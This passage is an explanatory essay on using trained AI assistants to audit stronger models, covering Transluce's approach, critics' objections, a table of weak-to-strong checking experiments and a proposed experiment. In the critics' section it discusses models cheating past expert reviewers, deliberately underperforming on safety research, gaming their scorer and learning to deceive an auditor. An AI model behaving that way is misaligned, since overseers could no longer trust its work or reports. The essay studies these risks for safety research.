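The plan depends on tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a long search to find a conversation in which a model encourages self-harm, but another language model can easily recognise one. Its verdicts can then be used as the reward for training an assistant to find such conversations. Neuron descriptions can also be checked automatically, because a simulator can test them against real activations. An explainer that Transluce trained from a Llama model with 8 billion weights wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, which was probably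 at least ten times as large. This shows that specialised training can make up for smaller size when there is a good automatic score.

Critics point out that the most worrying cases may have no such score. For example, a model might cheat in a way that fools expert programmers, or deliberately do poor work on safety research. Transluce expects that such behaviour can be broken down into simpler, easily checked parts. Debate relies on much the same assumption, which fails for obfuscated arguments.

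An assistant could also learn to produce whatever its scorer rates highly. Transluce accepts that its explainer probably learned to write to suit the simulator, although higher-scoring descriptions also seemed better to researchers who read them.

Another worry is that if developers trained a model until the assistant no longer found anything wrong, the model might learn to deceive the assistant. Using the assistant only for audits would give the model less opportunity to learn this, but would also make the assistant less useful. Developers could sometimes trace bad behaviour to its source and fix it there instead, but critics doubt that this would always work. Transluce agrees with most of this, and thinks that studying how training data shapes a model's behaviour is a good way to approach the problem. It also argues that a small assistant is less likely to develop dangerous aims of its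 own. That is a reason to trust the assistant, but a much stronger model might still learn to fool it.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

There appears to be no published experiment in which a weaker language model checks claims about a stronger model's internals against ground truth, although research on the subject is growing quickly and somebody may have tried it. The existing experiments each lack part of it:

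| Experiment | Interpreter, judge or teacher | What it worked with | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on GPT-2's neurons | Much stronger | Activations | When each neuron was active |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | About equal, or larger | Activations, except for hints | Automatic labels and results of experiments |
| Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues | About equal | Activations | Made-up facts |
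| Audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 for a planted objective | Newer and stronger | Outputs and activations | The planted objective |
| Goel and colleagues, judges | Weaker or stronger | Outputs | Exam answers |
| Anthropic, weak teacher | Weaker | Its own answers, as training data | Correct answers |
| Engels and colleagues | Weaker | Moves in a game | The rules of the game |

Using Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B comes fairly close to testing whether a weaker interpreter can check a stronger system, since Qwen was the better explainer of the two. But the models are similar in size, and Llama was predicting results rather than checking someone else's claims.

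Dingeto's probe comes closer in another way, because it was a simple classifier, far weaker than the language model it read. But it could check only facts selected in advance, and could not have evaluated a new claim written in English.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They would first use swaps and knockouts to establish a few hundred facts about what the parts of a strong model do. Another strong model would then write an explanation for each, half of them true and half subtly false, and weaker models of several sizes would try to tell which were true. Some of these checkers would only read the explanations, while others could also run a limited number of experiments on the strong model. The results would show how quickly accuracy falls as the capability gap grows, and how much of that loss checkers can recover with access to the model's internals. However,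 researchers can establish only facts they already know how to test, so the experiment would leave out the claims that weaker checkers most need help with.
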